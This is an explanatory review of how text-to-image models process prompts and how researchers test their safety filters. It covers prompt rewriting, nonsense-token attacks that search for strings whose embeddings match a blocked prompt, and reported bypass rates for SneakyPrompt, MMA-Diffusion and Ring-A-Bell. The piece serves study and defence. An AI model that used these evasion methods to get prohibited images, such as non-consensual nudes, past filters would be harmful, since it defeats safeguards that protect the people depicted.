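# Adversarial prompt rewriting and language understanding in text-to-image models

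## What happens between a prompt and a finished image?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. Companies that run these models refuse some requests, and researchers test the refusals by trying to get around them. One method is to reword a blocked request in fluent, innocent-looking language so that it passes the filters but still produces the image originally requested. A model that understands language better can presumably follow a more roundabout description, which might make it easier to misuse, but developers can also build filters out of language models. Judging whether such filters offset any added risk requires knowing which parts of a system process the prompt, and how.

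The stakes are clearest with nudification apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude images without their consent. Michael McNamara, who helped steer a ban on the apps through the legislature, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that they harm "real people, overwhelmingly women". The EU ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Under the provisional deal described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems that companies market without reasonable safety measures against such use, so the strength of those measures is now partly a legal matter.

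### From the prompt to the generator

In some services, a language model works on the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. ChatGPT Images 2.0, whose underlying model is GPT-Image-2, has a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about the request. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the product, says this turns "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". Given a harmless prompt such as "a lighthouse on a rocky coast at dusk, in watercolour", the model might add a particular style of masonry or a colour for the sky. This step is optional, but it matters for safety because the text that reaches the generator may differ from what the user typed. A rewrite could remove something objectionable, or spell out something the user had only hinted at.

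A filter called the prompt checker then reads the text and decides whether the system may generate an image. The simplest checkers look for words on a list. Others are classifiers, small models that developers have trained to sort text into allowed and forbidden, and some are full language models with instructions to apply a policy. *JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks and filters by Jin, Weng and colleagues, compared all three kinds. The word matcher took about 1 millisecond per prompt, the small classifiers took between 17 and 31 milliseconds, and Llama-Guard-3, a language model built for moderation, took about 1.4 seconds.

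The lighthouse prompt contains nothing objectionable, so it goes on to the text encoder, the part of an image generator that converts the prompt into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In a diffusion model, the kind of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, everything after this point uses the embedding instead of the words themselves.

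### How a diffusion model uses the embedding

Stable Diffusion is the standard example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) divide it into three parts in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and can expand such a grid back into a picture. A text encoder called CLIP produces the prompt's embedding. The denoising network uses that embedding to produce the grid that the autoencoder expands into the finished image.

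To train that network, developers compress a captioned picture into a grid and add random noise in small steps until only noise is left. The network receives a noisy grid, the step number and the caption's embedding, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. After enough pictures, the network can separate the noise from an image of a lighthouse, provided that it also receives the embedding of a caption that mentions a lighthouse.

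Generation runs the process in reverse. The system starts from a grid of pure noise, with no picture underneath, and asks the network what the noise is. It asks twice at every step, once with the prompt's embedding and once with an empty prompt, and combines the answers:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)]

Here z is the current grid, t the step, c the embedding of the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and ε the network's prediction of the noise. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and α, a number greater than 1, amplifies it. If the network predicts 0.2 for one cell of the grid without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and α is 5, the system uses 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. It removes noise accordingly and repeats the process at the next step. The embedding therefore affects the picture at every step. After the last one, the autoencoder expands the final grid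 into a watercolour of a lighthouse.

The prompt checker and the text encoder process the same prompt separately, and nothing in the design keeps their results consistent. To get past the checker, an attacker needs a prompt that the checker accepts as harmless but whose embedding still steers the image toward the forbidden subject. The encoder's limits restrict which prompts can work, since Stable Diffusion has trouble even attaching the right properties to the right objects.

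### Image generation inside a language model

Newer systems integrate the language model much more closely with image generation. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o, it contrasted the new system, "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", with its earlier generator DALL·E, which "operates as a diffusion model". An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the earlier ones, which is also how a language model writes a sentence. The network that interprets the request and the network that makes the picture are then linked by more than a single list of numbers.

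Google's Nano Banana 2 is the same general type of system. Its model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026), uses the system's official name and describes a "natively multimodal" reasoning model based on Gemini 3 Flash. The model accepts up to a million tokens (the small chunks in which such models handle data) of text, images, audio and video, and returns images and text. Neither this card nor OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 explains how the pixels are generated, so these products may still use diffusion.

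A multimodal language model, which handles images as well as text, now interprets the prompt using its general knowledge. If asked for "the tower whose lamp keeps ships off the rocks", it has a good chance of drawing a lighthouse even though the prompt never uses the word. The same knowledge gives it a good chance of recognizing what the user wants, and a developer can train it to decline.

Whichever kind of generator made the picture, an image checker may inspect it before the user sees it. This filter has a big advantage over the prompt checker because it can recognize a lighthouse, for example, however the user worded the request.

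### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets prohibited content out of a system whose safeguards should have blocked it. Jin and colleagues make this precise. They treat the system as three functions. The prompt checker Cp gives 1 if a prompt may proceed and 0 if not. The generator D turns a prompt into an image. The image checker Ci gives 1 if the user may see the image. Two more functions serve only for measurement: a judge, which gives 1 if an image is harmful, and an alignment score between 0 and 1 for how well an image matches a prompt. An attack J takes a prohibited prompt p and turns it into an adversarial prompt J(p). It succeeds if:

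- Cp(J(p)) = 1: the new prompt passes the prompt checker;
- Ci(D(J(p))) = 1: the resulting image passes the image checker;
- Judge(D(J(p))) = 1: the image is harmful;
- Align(p, D(J(p))) = 1: the image matches the *original* request.

(Jin and colleagues also list, as a separate condition, that the generator really produces prohibited content. The judge's verdict is how anyone would establish that.)

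Suppose a service bans pictures of lighthouses, and a user rewords a prompt to get one. If the prompt checker stops the reworded prompt, no image is generated. If the prompt gets through but the image checker blocks the picture, the generator has drawn a lighthouse that the user never receives, so the safeguards as a whole have worked even though the prompt checker failed.

Now suppose that an adversarial prompt gets through both filters, but the picture shows an empty beach because the rewording was so vague that it lost the lighthouse. A study that reports only the bypass rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get through the filters, counts this as a success. The attack success rate does not, because it also requires the image to contain the prohibited content. Its definition therefore includes a judge, which must be separate from the image checker. A successful jailbreak is an image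 that the checker classifies as safe and the judge classifies as harmful, so no attack could succeed if one program did both jobs. If the judge wrongly classifies an image as harmful, the attack is recorded as a success and looks just like a real one.

The alignment condition is the most debatable of the four. Suppose the service also bans windmills, and a prompt meant to produce a lighthouse produces a windmill instead. The image is prohibited, but it isn't what the original prompt asked for. Requiring a match stops an attack from scoring well by producing whatever forbidden subject is easiest, which makes sense for comparing attacks. But a company responsible for the service would surely count the windmill as a failure, and OpenAI's own tests, discussed below, count any image that breaks policy. Researchers also have to pick a cut-off for alignment, because a score between 0 and 1 will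 hardly ever equal exactly 1.

Jin and colleagues also define an ideal system as one that lets no prohibited prompt through. That standard alone is too easy to meet, since a service could do so by refusing everything. It doesn't account for over-refusal, the blocking of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A filter strict enough to catch every hint of a lighthouse will presumably refuse some pictures of ordinary towers.

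### Who controls the safeguards

Jin and colleagues sort safeguards into external and internal ones. The prompt checker and the image checker are external because they run before and after the generator without changing it. Internal safeguards change the generator itself. For example, concept erasure alters a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it can no longer depict a chosen subject, or at least not easily.

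In a hosted service, the company runs every stage on its own computers. The user sends text, gets back an image or a refusal, and cannot skip a stage. At most, the user can adjust how strict the moderation is. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on commercial systems, used an interface to OpenAI's image models that offered a strict default level of moderation and a much more permissive alternative, both defined by OpenAI.

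When a model's weights are available for anyone to download, the person running it decides whether to use filters. The filters are separate software around the generator, and the denoising procedure described above turns noise and an embedding into a picture whether or not another program has inspected the prompt. In its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, reports having in-house text filters and image classifiers, but such filters work only where someone chooses to run them. Safeguards within the model itself are included in the download, although the owner of a copy can train it further and may undo them.

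In the notation above, leaving out the filters sets Cp and Ci to 1 for every input. The first two conditions then hold automatically, and "jailbreak" no longer fits well because there is no filter to bypass. Researchers who want to study filters on an open model have to add their own. Kharlapenko and colleagues attached OpenAI's moderation tool to the input and output of FLUX.2-klein-9B, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, and set the tool's strictness themselves. A success rate measured this way reflects the chosen filter at least as much as the generator.

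This affects how to read the literature, because most of the attacks and defences in Zhang and colleagues' survey were developed on Stable Diffusion. That was a reasonable choice in 2024. According to the survey, the model had produced over 12 billion images, 80 percent of all AI images on the internet. OpenAI's users now make that many in three weeks, and nobody outside the company can remove its filters.

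### The layers that Google and OpenAI describe

Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2 lists filtering of the training data, several kinds of training that steer the model's behaviour, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", but gives no figures for how much each measure stops. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2 and the older DALL·E 3 as all combining a classifier on the prompt, moderation of the finished image, and a generator trained to avoid prohibited content.

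OpenAI gives much more detail for Images 2.0. Safety classifiers can block a request before it reaches the image model. A "safety reasoning model", which is a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies, then checks the input text and images and the output image. OpenAI tested these layers with prompts written to produce violations. It let the generator run and used an automated grader to identify the images that broke policy, based on a consensus of ten judgements. It then worked out which of those images each layer would have caught.

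| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

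The prompts were deliberately hostile, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary use produces violating images. Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often, which OpenAI attributes to training that teaches the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. But the remaining violations were harder to catch, and the prompt layer missed more than half of them, plausibly because the thinking model had already made the blatant requests safe and left the ones whose text shows few signs of a violation. In the end, the two modes let through almost the same share.

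The image layer also stopped more violating images than the prompt layer. Of the 685 violating images in standard mode, 156 would have reached the user with the prompt layer alone, and 87 with the image layer alone. This fits the lighthouse argument that rewording a prompt can hide its subject more easily from a filter that checks text than from one that checks the image.

Besides producing nudity, an image generator can give out harmful information if it knows enough. OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine infographics that Images 2.0 produced from prompts about dangerous substances. In limited cases, the expert found them accurate enough to potentially help a novice. The company therefore applies a separate biological-risk policy to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

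For the next version, the company moved further toward filters that understand language. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request first and a later monitor trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt. The system also examines the prompt together with any uploaded picture to catch malicious edits. On a new set of adversarial prompts, the two models in this release showed the user an unsafe image 1.09 and 1.41 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. The lower rates are encouraging, but neither difference was statistically significant.

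In the same tests, each layer's contribution to safety varied widely by subject. About 90 percent of the adversarial prompts on political subjects produced a safe picture, which left little for the filters to block. For sexual content, the category closest to the EU ban, 10 to 15 percent did, depending on the model. The filters blocked nearly all the rest, so protection in this category comes almost entirely from the external safeguards.

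## How much of a prompt's meaning does an image model grasp?

A rewriting attack works only if the image model can follow the rewritten prompt. Early open models often failed on much simpler prompts. Given "a red lighthouse and a white boat", they might draw a white lighthouse, make everything red or leave out the boat. Much of the research on these errors concerns CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL. Newer generators use encoders taken from language models, which handle language far better, but it is less clear how much of that ability shows in the images.

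### How CLIP learns to match captions with pictures

CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures, a figure given in *oboro* (2025), a paper about a newer image model. Each encoder produces an embedding, and CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture by how similar the two embeddings are. Training works on random batches of captioned pictures. It raises the similarity of each picture to its own caption and lowers its similarity to every other caption in the batch. For one picture, training tries to reduce this quantity:

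loss = −log [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)) ]

Here s₁ is the picture's similarity to its own caption, and s₂ to sₙ are its similarities to the other captions. When the right caption scores much higher than the rest, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The full loss also has a scaling factor and a second term that does the same for each caption.

Suppose a picture shows a red lighthouse and a white boat, and the encoders use a crude rule that adds one point of similarity for each colour or object in the caption that also appears in the picture. The correct caption, "a red lighthouse and a white boat", gets 4 points. Of the other captions in the batch, "a red bus in the rain" gets 1 point, and "a dog on a beach" and "a bowl of soup" get 0. The fraction is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰), or about 0.92, so the loss is already small.

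But "a white lighthouse and a red boat" would also get 4 points because it contains the same words. If that caption were in the batch, the fraction would fall to 0.48, and training would push the encoders to tell the two captions apart. A random batch will hardly ever contain such a pair, so the crude encoders can do well without learning which colour belongs to which object. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour because the encoder treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

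Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this explanation by shuffling the words of captions in two standard collections and asking CLIP and three similar models to match them with pictures. Most did only slightly worse than with the original captions. The researchers also asked the models to choose between two captions that differed only in which attribute went with which object. For a picture of a crouched cat and an open door, for example, the wrong caption mentioned an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 62 percent of the time, when guessing would average 50 percent. BLIP, another of the four, reached 88 percent, so the weakness isn't inevitable in models that match text with pictures.

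*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test, with 400 examples put together by experts. Each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". A model earns the text score for an example if it picks the right caption for both pictures, and the image score if it picks the right picture for both captions. It earns the group score if it earns both the text and image scores.

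| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

CLIP did slightly better than guessing on the text score and clearly worse on the other two. A model that favours one of the two pictures regardless of the caption can score below chance, because it gets one answer right and the other wrong, which counts as a failure. Some examples are also difficult for reasons other than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5 percent require complex reasoning and 12.5 percent contain unusual text.

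### Does the text encoder lose the information?

Both tests require CLIP to compare text with pictures, so a failure doesn't show where the problem lies. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, therefore examined the text and image embeddings separately. For artificial scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the dataset.

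The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that receive only an embedding. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the cylinder, and so on. On combinations absent from their training data, the probes were right 95 to 99 percent of the time with picture embeddings and at least 99 percent with text embeddings. Each embedding therefore contains the links between attributes and objects, but CLIP encodes them differently in text and in pictures, so they are lost when the two embeddings are compared.

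Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied CLIP's text embeddings by a single learned matrix, leaving CLIP unchanged, and raised its accuracy at matching captions to images to between 94 and 97 percent. The same approach raised CLIP's accuracy from 63 to 69 percent on the attribute test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and from 63 to 82 percent on a test of relations. Retraining all of CLIP with scrambled captions in the batches gave similar accuracy, at 71 and 81 percent.

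The result matters for image generation because a diffusion model learns its own way of using the text embedding (in practice, one list of numbers for each token) instead of using CLIP's comparison. A generator could therefore get the colours right even though its text encoder comes from a model that fails Winoground.

As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to behave like a bag of words, and probes still reached 85 percent on the text embeddings. The real gap is therefore between 85 and 100 percent, much smaller than a comparison with random guessing suggests. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates a general limitation of probes with block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word. Similarly,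 a probe can show that an embedding contains some information without showing that the rest of the system uses it.

Images from CLIP-based generators suggest that these models grasp a prompt's meaning poorly. In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error. In concept loss, an object or attribute from the prompt is missing, so "a brown boat and a blue cat" might produce only a boat. In concept confusion, an attribute ends up on the wrong object or two objects blend together. They examined 220 images that contained both requested objects and found that the second-mentioned object's attribute was missing or wrong much more often than the first's.

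Hong and colleagues traced these errors partly to the way CLIP processes a prompt. Its text encoder computes each token's embedding from only that token and the ones before it. Later words tend to get less distinctive embeddings, closer to the average of all CLIP embeddings. To test whether this causes the errors, they changed the embeddings directly. Moving them toward the average raised the rate of concept loss from 27.3 to 35.7 percent, and moving them away lowered it to 22.3 percent. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give because changing the embeddings changed the pictures.

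The team then developed a correction that edits only the text embedding. On a standard test of whether objects have the right colours, it raised SDXL's score from 0.594 to 0.700. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where CLIP isn't the only text encoder, the score rose only from 0.777 to 0.783. A good part of SDXL's colour errors therefore seems to come from the text embedding, and the newer model has fewer such errors left to fix.

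CLIP is also sensitive to changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) made small changes to 190 video-search queries and used seven CLIP variants to rank about a million video frames by how well they matched. The baseline instability was 0.568, on a scale where 0 means an identical ranking. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the results far more than typing errors did. But relative to the change in the embedding, the ranking changed most after trivial edits such as a different punctuation mark, which barely moved the embedding but still changed the ranking noticeably.

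For an attacker, this makes rewording something of a gamble, since a sentence that means the same to a person may steer the image somewhere else. A filter built on CLIP would have the same problem in reverse. The variant in the study whose text encoder came from Llama 3, a large language model, coped better with paraphrases, though it did poorly when the researchers cut the queries down to keywords. (CLIP's encoder even responds to invented words, which early attacks exploited.)

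### Text encoders from language models

Developers can train a language model on text that has no picture attached, which *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) estimates can provide about ten times as much material. In 2022, Google's Imagen used the encoder of T5, a language model trained only on text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected at the time that T5 explained Imagen's better results on composition. T5 is also much larger than CLIP. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives about 4.7 billion parameters for the T5-XXL encoder and 354 million for one of the bigger CLIP encoders.

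Most developers of open models have since moved in this direction. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen et al., 2026) and *i1* (Zeng, Luo et al., 2026) describe the change, which the following table summarizes.

| Image model | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5-XXL |
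| FLUX.2 | A language model from the Mistral or Qwen3 family, depending on the version |
| Qwen-Image | A language model that also handles images |
| i1 | T5Gemma-2B, a recent successor to T5 |

Not everyone agrees that stronger language ability is worth the trade-offs. Yuan-TecSwin uses a multilingual version of CLIP, on the grounds that prompts are rarely long or complex and that CLIP, like an image generator, learns from captioned pictures.

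The best evidence against that view comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAN-TED*, who trained diffusion models with different text encoders and used another model to judge how well the images matched difficult prompts. With UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5, the score was 54.67. Qwen3-8B, a language model, brought it to 72.42. Qwen3-VL-8B, which also handles images, reached 76.17, and a version that the team trained further for this purpose reached 77.41. (The last two also had the advantage of combining information from all of the encoder's layers, where the others used only the final one.)

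Other studies are less favourable to ordinary language models. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* reports that four popular ones did worse than T5 when the generator used only their final layer. Zeng and colleagues got their best results from the T5Gemma family, and its 9-billion-parameter version was not necessarily better than the 2-billion one. They also enlarged the adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the generator can use. With the same text encoder, this raised the score on a test of long text inside images from 0.211 to 0.414. The adapter can evidently matter as much as the choice of language model.

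Spingarn and colleagues go further and question whether generators need the encoder's understanding of sentences at all. They replaced the embedding of each word in a prompt with an average taken from unrelated sentences in which the same word appeared at the same position. For example, the average for "red" as the second word of a prompt contains the word's meaning and position, but not what is supposed to be red. They gave these embeddings to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein without retraining the models. A vision-language model then compared the resulting images with normal ones, without being told which was which.

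The images were about as good as the normal ones, even for prompts that required the right number of objects or the right colour on each. The models also distinguished "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". The image-generating network in these models can evidently infer how the words relate to each other without help from the text encoder. This helps to explain how generators improved at composition, and it means that a better text encoder doesn't automatically improve a model's understanding of sentences. But the prompts mostly named the things to be drawn, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would handle a prompt like "the tower whose lamp keeps ships off the rocks", where the subject follows only from the words taken together.

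### How well current models follow prompts

On the composition tests that Hong and colleagues used, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored higher than SDXL in every category. The gain was large for colours (0.777 compared with 0.594) but modest for complex prompts (0.505 compared with 0.444). The two models differ in much more than their text encoders, so the gains can't be credited to the encoders alone.

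Benchmark scores of this kind also depend heavily on how the prompts are phrased. Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on long captions, and it scored 0.17 on GenEval, a common test of composition that uses short prompts. When they repeated each prompt 12 times, the score rose to 0.49. Repetition adds no meaning, so the model must have been able to follow many of these prompts already and failed because they were shorter than anything in its training. When a small language model expanded the prompts into descriptive paragraphs, the score reached 0.73. A service that rewrites prompts before generating, as ChatGPT Images 2.0 can in its thinking mode, may therefore follow instructions much better than its image generator could alone.

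Negation remains a serious weakness of image models. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven set-ups of open models, including FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 4,800 prompts and more than 200,000 images. Each prompt specified something that had to be true of the picture, something that had to be false, or both. An image also had to contain every object in the prompt, so a model couldn't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

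The models succeeded 85.0 percent of the time when a prompt asked for a particular colour, but only 31.3 percent of the time when it ruled one out, as in "a non-red cup". A model that ignored the phrase and picked one of the benchmark's ten colours at random would do better, since it would usually avoid red. Naming a colour apparently makes it more likely to appear, even when the prompt forbids it. The effect of negation varied by subject and was close to zero for statements about whether objects were near each other (45.8 and 43.2 percent).

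Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder designed to handle negation didn't help much either, raising its accuracy from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. This fits the finding by Spingarn and colleagues that much of the processing happens in the generator, which had learned to use the old encoder. How the generator and the language model are combined may also matter. FLUX.2-dev did best on prompts with a single positive statement, but Janus-Pro-7B, a multimodal language model that generates images itself, did best on those with a single negated one.

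Commercial systems seem to have the same problem to a lesser degree. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares pictures from prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with pictures from the matching positive prompts. Open models scored below 0.038 on its measure of sensitivity to negation, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09, which is still low. Both companies have since released newer models. For safety, a rewriting step should remove an unwanted subject from the prompt instead of telling the generator to avoid it.

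Prompts that only hint at their subject, or use language figuratively, require a different kind of understanding. Winoground included a small group of examples with non-literal captions, such as "it starts with Z and ends with A" for a picture of a zebra. CLIP's group score on these examples was 5.88 percent. People scored 41.18 percent, about half their usual rate, so some of the examples were hard or ambiguous for people too. The examples also test how well a model matches captions to images, not how well it generates images. Newer benchmarks test generation, including WISE, a test of world knowledge published in 2026.

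A language model that can solve such a riddle doesn't necessarily pass the solution on when it serves as a text encoder. Li and colleagues asked three encoders questions about detailed captions, and all three answered about 98 percent correctly. They then tested the embeddings alone, checking whether the embedding of a true statement was closer to the caption's embedding than those of several false statements were. The encoders got between 45 and 55 percent right, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and the second also depends on a small network that the researchers trained to summarize the embeddings. Still, a plausible reason for the gap is that a language model continues to compute as it writes an answer, whereas a diffusion model usually receives a fixed set of numbers from a single reading of the prompt.

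A developer can get around this by having the language model rewrite the prompt. If it turns "the tower whose lamp keeps ships off the rocks" into "a lighthouse on a rocky coast", the generator only has to draw what the new text names. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) proposes building prompt enhancement into the text encoder, so the separate step may eventually become unnecessary. Multimodal language models that generate images themselves can also use their knowledge more directly.

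### Three abilities that "understanding" covers

Millière and Buckner point out that "understanding" is ill-defined as something for a benchmark to measure. In the debate about the misuse of image models, it can refer to at least three abilities, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the others.

Parsing is the ability to turn a long, explicit description into a picture with the right objects, attributes and positions. Nearly all of the scores above measure parsing. It matters for decomposition attacks, which split one description into parts and describe each separately, because the generator has to put every part in the right place. A model that leaves out the second object in "a brown boat and a blue cat" will probably get a whole paragraph wrong. Current models parse much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did, so they can follow many prompts that would once have failed only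 because of poor parsing.

Inference is the ability to work out the subject of an implicit prompt, which suggests its subject without naming it. The lighthouse riddle is short and grammatically simple, so a model could parse it correctly and still draw some other tower. Inference also requires knowledge about the world. It can take place in the image generator, in the text encoder or in a language model that rewrites the prompt. ImplicitBench, covered later, measures how well image models infer unnamed subjects.

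Recognizing harm means identifying a request that the system should refuse. This requires knowing the rules as well as the subject. If a service bans lighthouses, a system that correctly infers a lighthouse from the riddle still has to connect it with the ban and then refuse the request. A word list can flag some banned requests without parsing or inference, but it will miss the riddle.

The difference is clearest when a language model serves as a text encoder. The same model might refuse a harmful request when used as a chatbot, but an encoder never writes a reply, so it cannot refuse. Safety training may leave some trace in the embedding, but the generator has learned only to produce images that fit captions, not to stop when such a trace is present. A developer who replaces CLIP with a language model may therefore gain parsing and some inference but almost no protection.

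A single multimodal language model can have all three abilities, whether it generates the image itself or sits in front of a separate generator. The developer still has to train it to refuse harmful requests or make them safe, as OpenAI did for its thinking mode. Without that training, a model that solves the lighthouse riddle will most likely just draw the lighthouse.

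## Why did early attacks use nonsense words?

In 2022, researchers found that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 drew birds when given a phrase made of invented words. They found such phrases by having the system generate pictures containing text, then using pieces of the garbled text as prompts. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) conjectured that CLIP's text encoder gave the phrase an embedding close to that of "bird". Some of the invented words worked much less consistently than others, but the paper warned that people might use gibberish to get past filters that check a prompt's text. Within about a year, several teams had automated the idea.

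### How an invented word can carry a blocked meaning

Suppose a service uses a word list to ban images of lighthouses. The filter compares characters, so it blocks "lighthouse" but accepts any string that isn't on the list. The text encoder can still produce an embedding for a prompt containing an invented word, because it splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and computes the embedding from those. According to Zhang and colleagues, Millière found that image models associate visual concepts with pieces of words, which helps explain why an invented word can have a predictable effect.

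Suppose for simplicity that embeddings have only two numbers. "Lighthouse" is (0.8, 0.6), an invented string is (0.6, 0.8) and "teapot" is (0.6, −0.8). Researchers usually compare embeddings by their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1, like these, is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. The invented string's similarity to "lighthouse" is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the similarity of "teapot" is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Both pass the word list, but only the invented string is likely to produce something like a lighthouse.

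A nonsense-token attack searches for such strings. If E(p) is the embedding of the blocked prompt p, and the prompt checker Cp gives 1 for prompts that it accepts, the attacker looks for a new prompt p′ that solves this problem:

maximize cos(E(p′), E(p)) subject to Cp(p′) = 1

An attack fails unless it both produces the intended picture and gets past the filter. An earlier method optimized meaningless strings to produce the right picture but didn't account for filters, and it produced no prohibited images in 5,000 attempts against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter.

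This formula doesn't require p′ to be a sentence. Fluent sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so an unrestricted search will nearly always end in gibberish. The search also takes relatively little computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, comparing CLIP embeddings is easier than optimizing the generator's internal states or the content of finished images. Early generators were also bad at following indirect descriptions, so a fluent prompt that only hinted at a lighthouse might not have produced a useful image.

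CLIP's sensitivity to odd strings can also ruin a harmless prompt. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023) reported that adding just five characters could make Stable Diffusion generate the wrong image. However, a changed image does not always mean the encoder failed. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), some small edits formed a different real word, and the generator correctly drew what the new word meant, so the researchers ruled out edits that created new words.

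### Three automated attacks from 2023

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) needed only the ability to send prompts to a service and a CLIP encoder on the attacker's own computer, and reported a bypass rate of 57.15 percent against DALL·E 2. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) needed full access to a text encoder's inner workings, and reported that 83.37 percent of its prompts got at least one explicit image out of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in four tries. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) needed a text encoder but no access to the target system, and reported that its prompts raised one concept-erased model's share of nude images from 12.63 to 35.79 percent.

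SneakyPrompt shows most clearly how little protection a word list offers. The list in the study blocked all 200 original prompts, yet the attack bypassed it every time, after an average of just over two queries. A small trained classifier blocked 94 percent of the original prompts but resisted the attack somewhat better, with a bypass rate of 78.84 percent after about 20 queries. Prompts that had passed a text filter once always passed it again, because the text was the same. Against image filters, reused prompts worked only 59 to 72 percent of the time, because the picture differs from run to run.

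These are all bypass rates, not attack success rates. The researchers compared the resulting images with the intended ones as whole collections rather than one by one.

The first version of *SneakyPrompt* used invented strings, which the researchers demonstrated with a harmless filter that banned cats and dogs. In the final version, the replacements could be ordinary English words that made no sense in context. This worked almost as well when the filters also rejected every non-English word. The bypass rate against the classifier, for example, fell only to 73.61 percent. A spelling check is therefore a weak defence, because a prompt can consist entirely of dictionary words and still be nonsense. (The researchers reported their findings to both companies before publishing. Stability AI expressed interest in developing better filters with them, and OpenAI did not respond.)

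MMA-Diffusion's success rates depend heavily on how successes are counted. The paper reported rates of 83.33 percent on Midjourney and 90 percent on Leonardo.Ai, two commercial services, using prompts developed on Stable Diffusion. But the researchers tried ten adversarial prompts for each of 30 targets and counted a target as a success if at least one prompt worked. The targets also included political and horror images, which Midjourney moderated less strictly than sexual ones. Of the prompts for sexual content, 22 percent passed Midjourney's filter, and 18 percent of those produced an explicit image, for an overall rate of 3.96 percent. Leonardo.Ai's rate in the same category was 38 percent.

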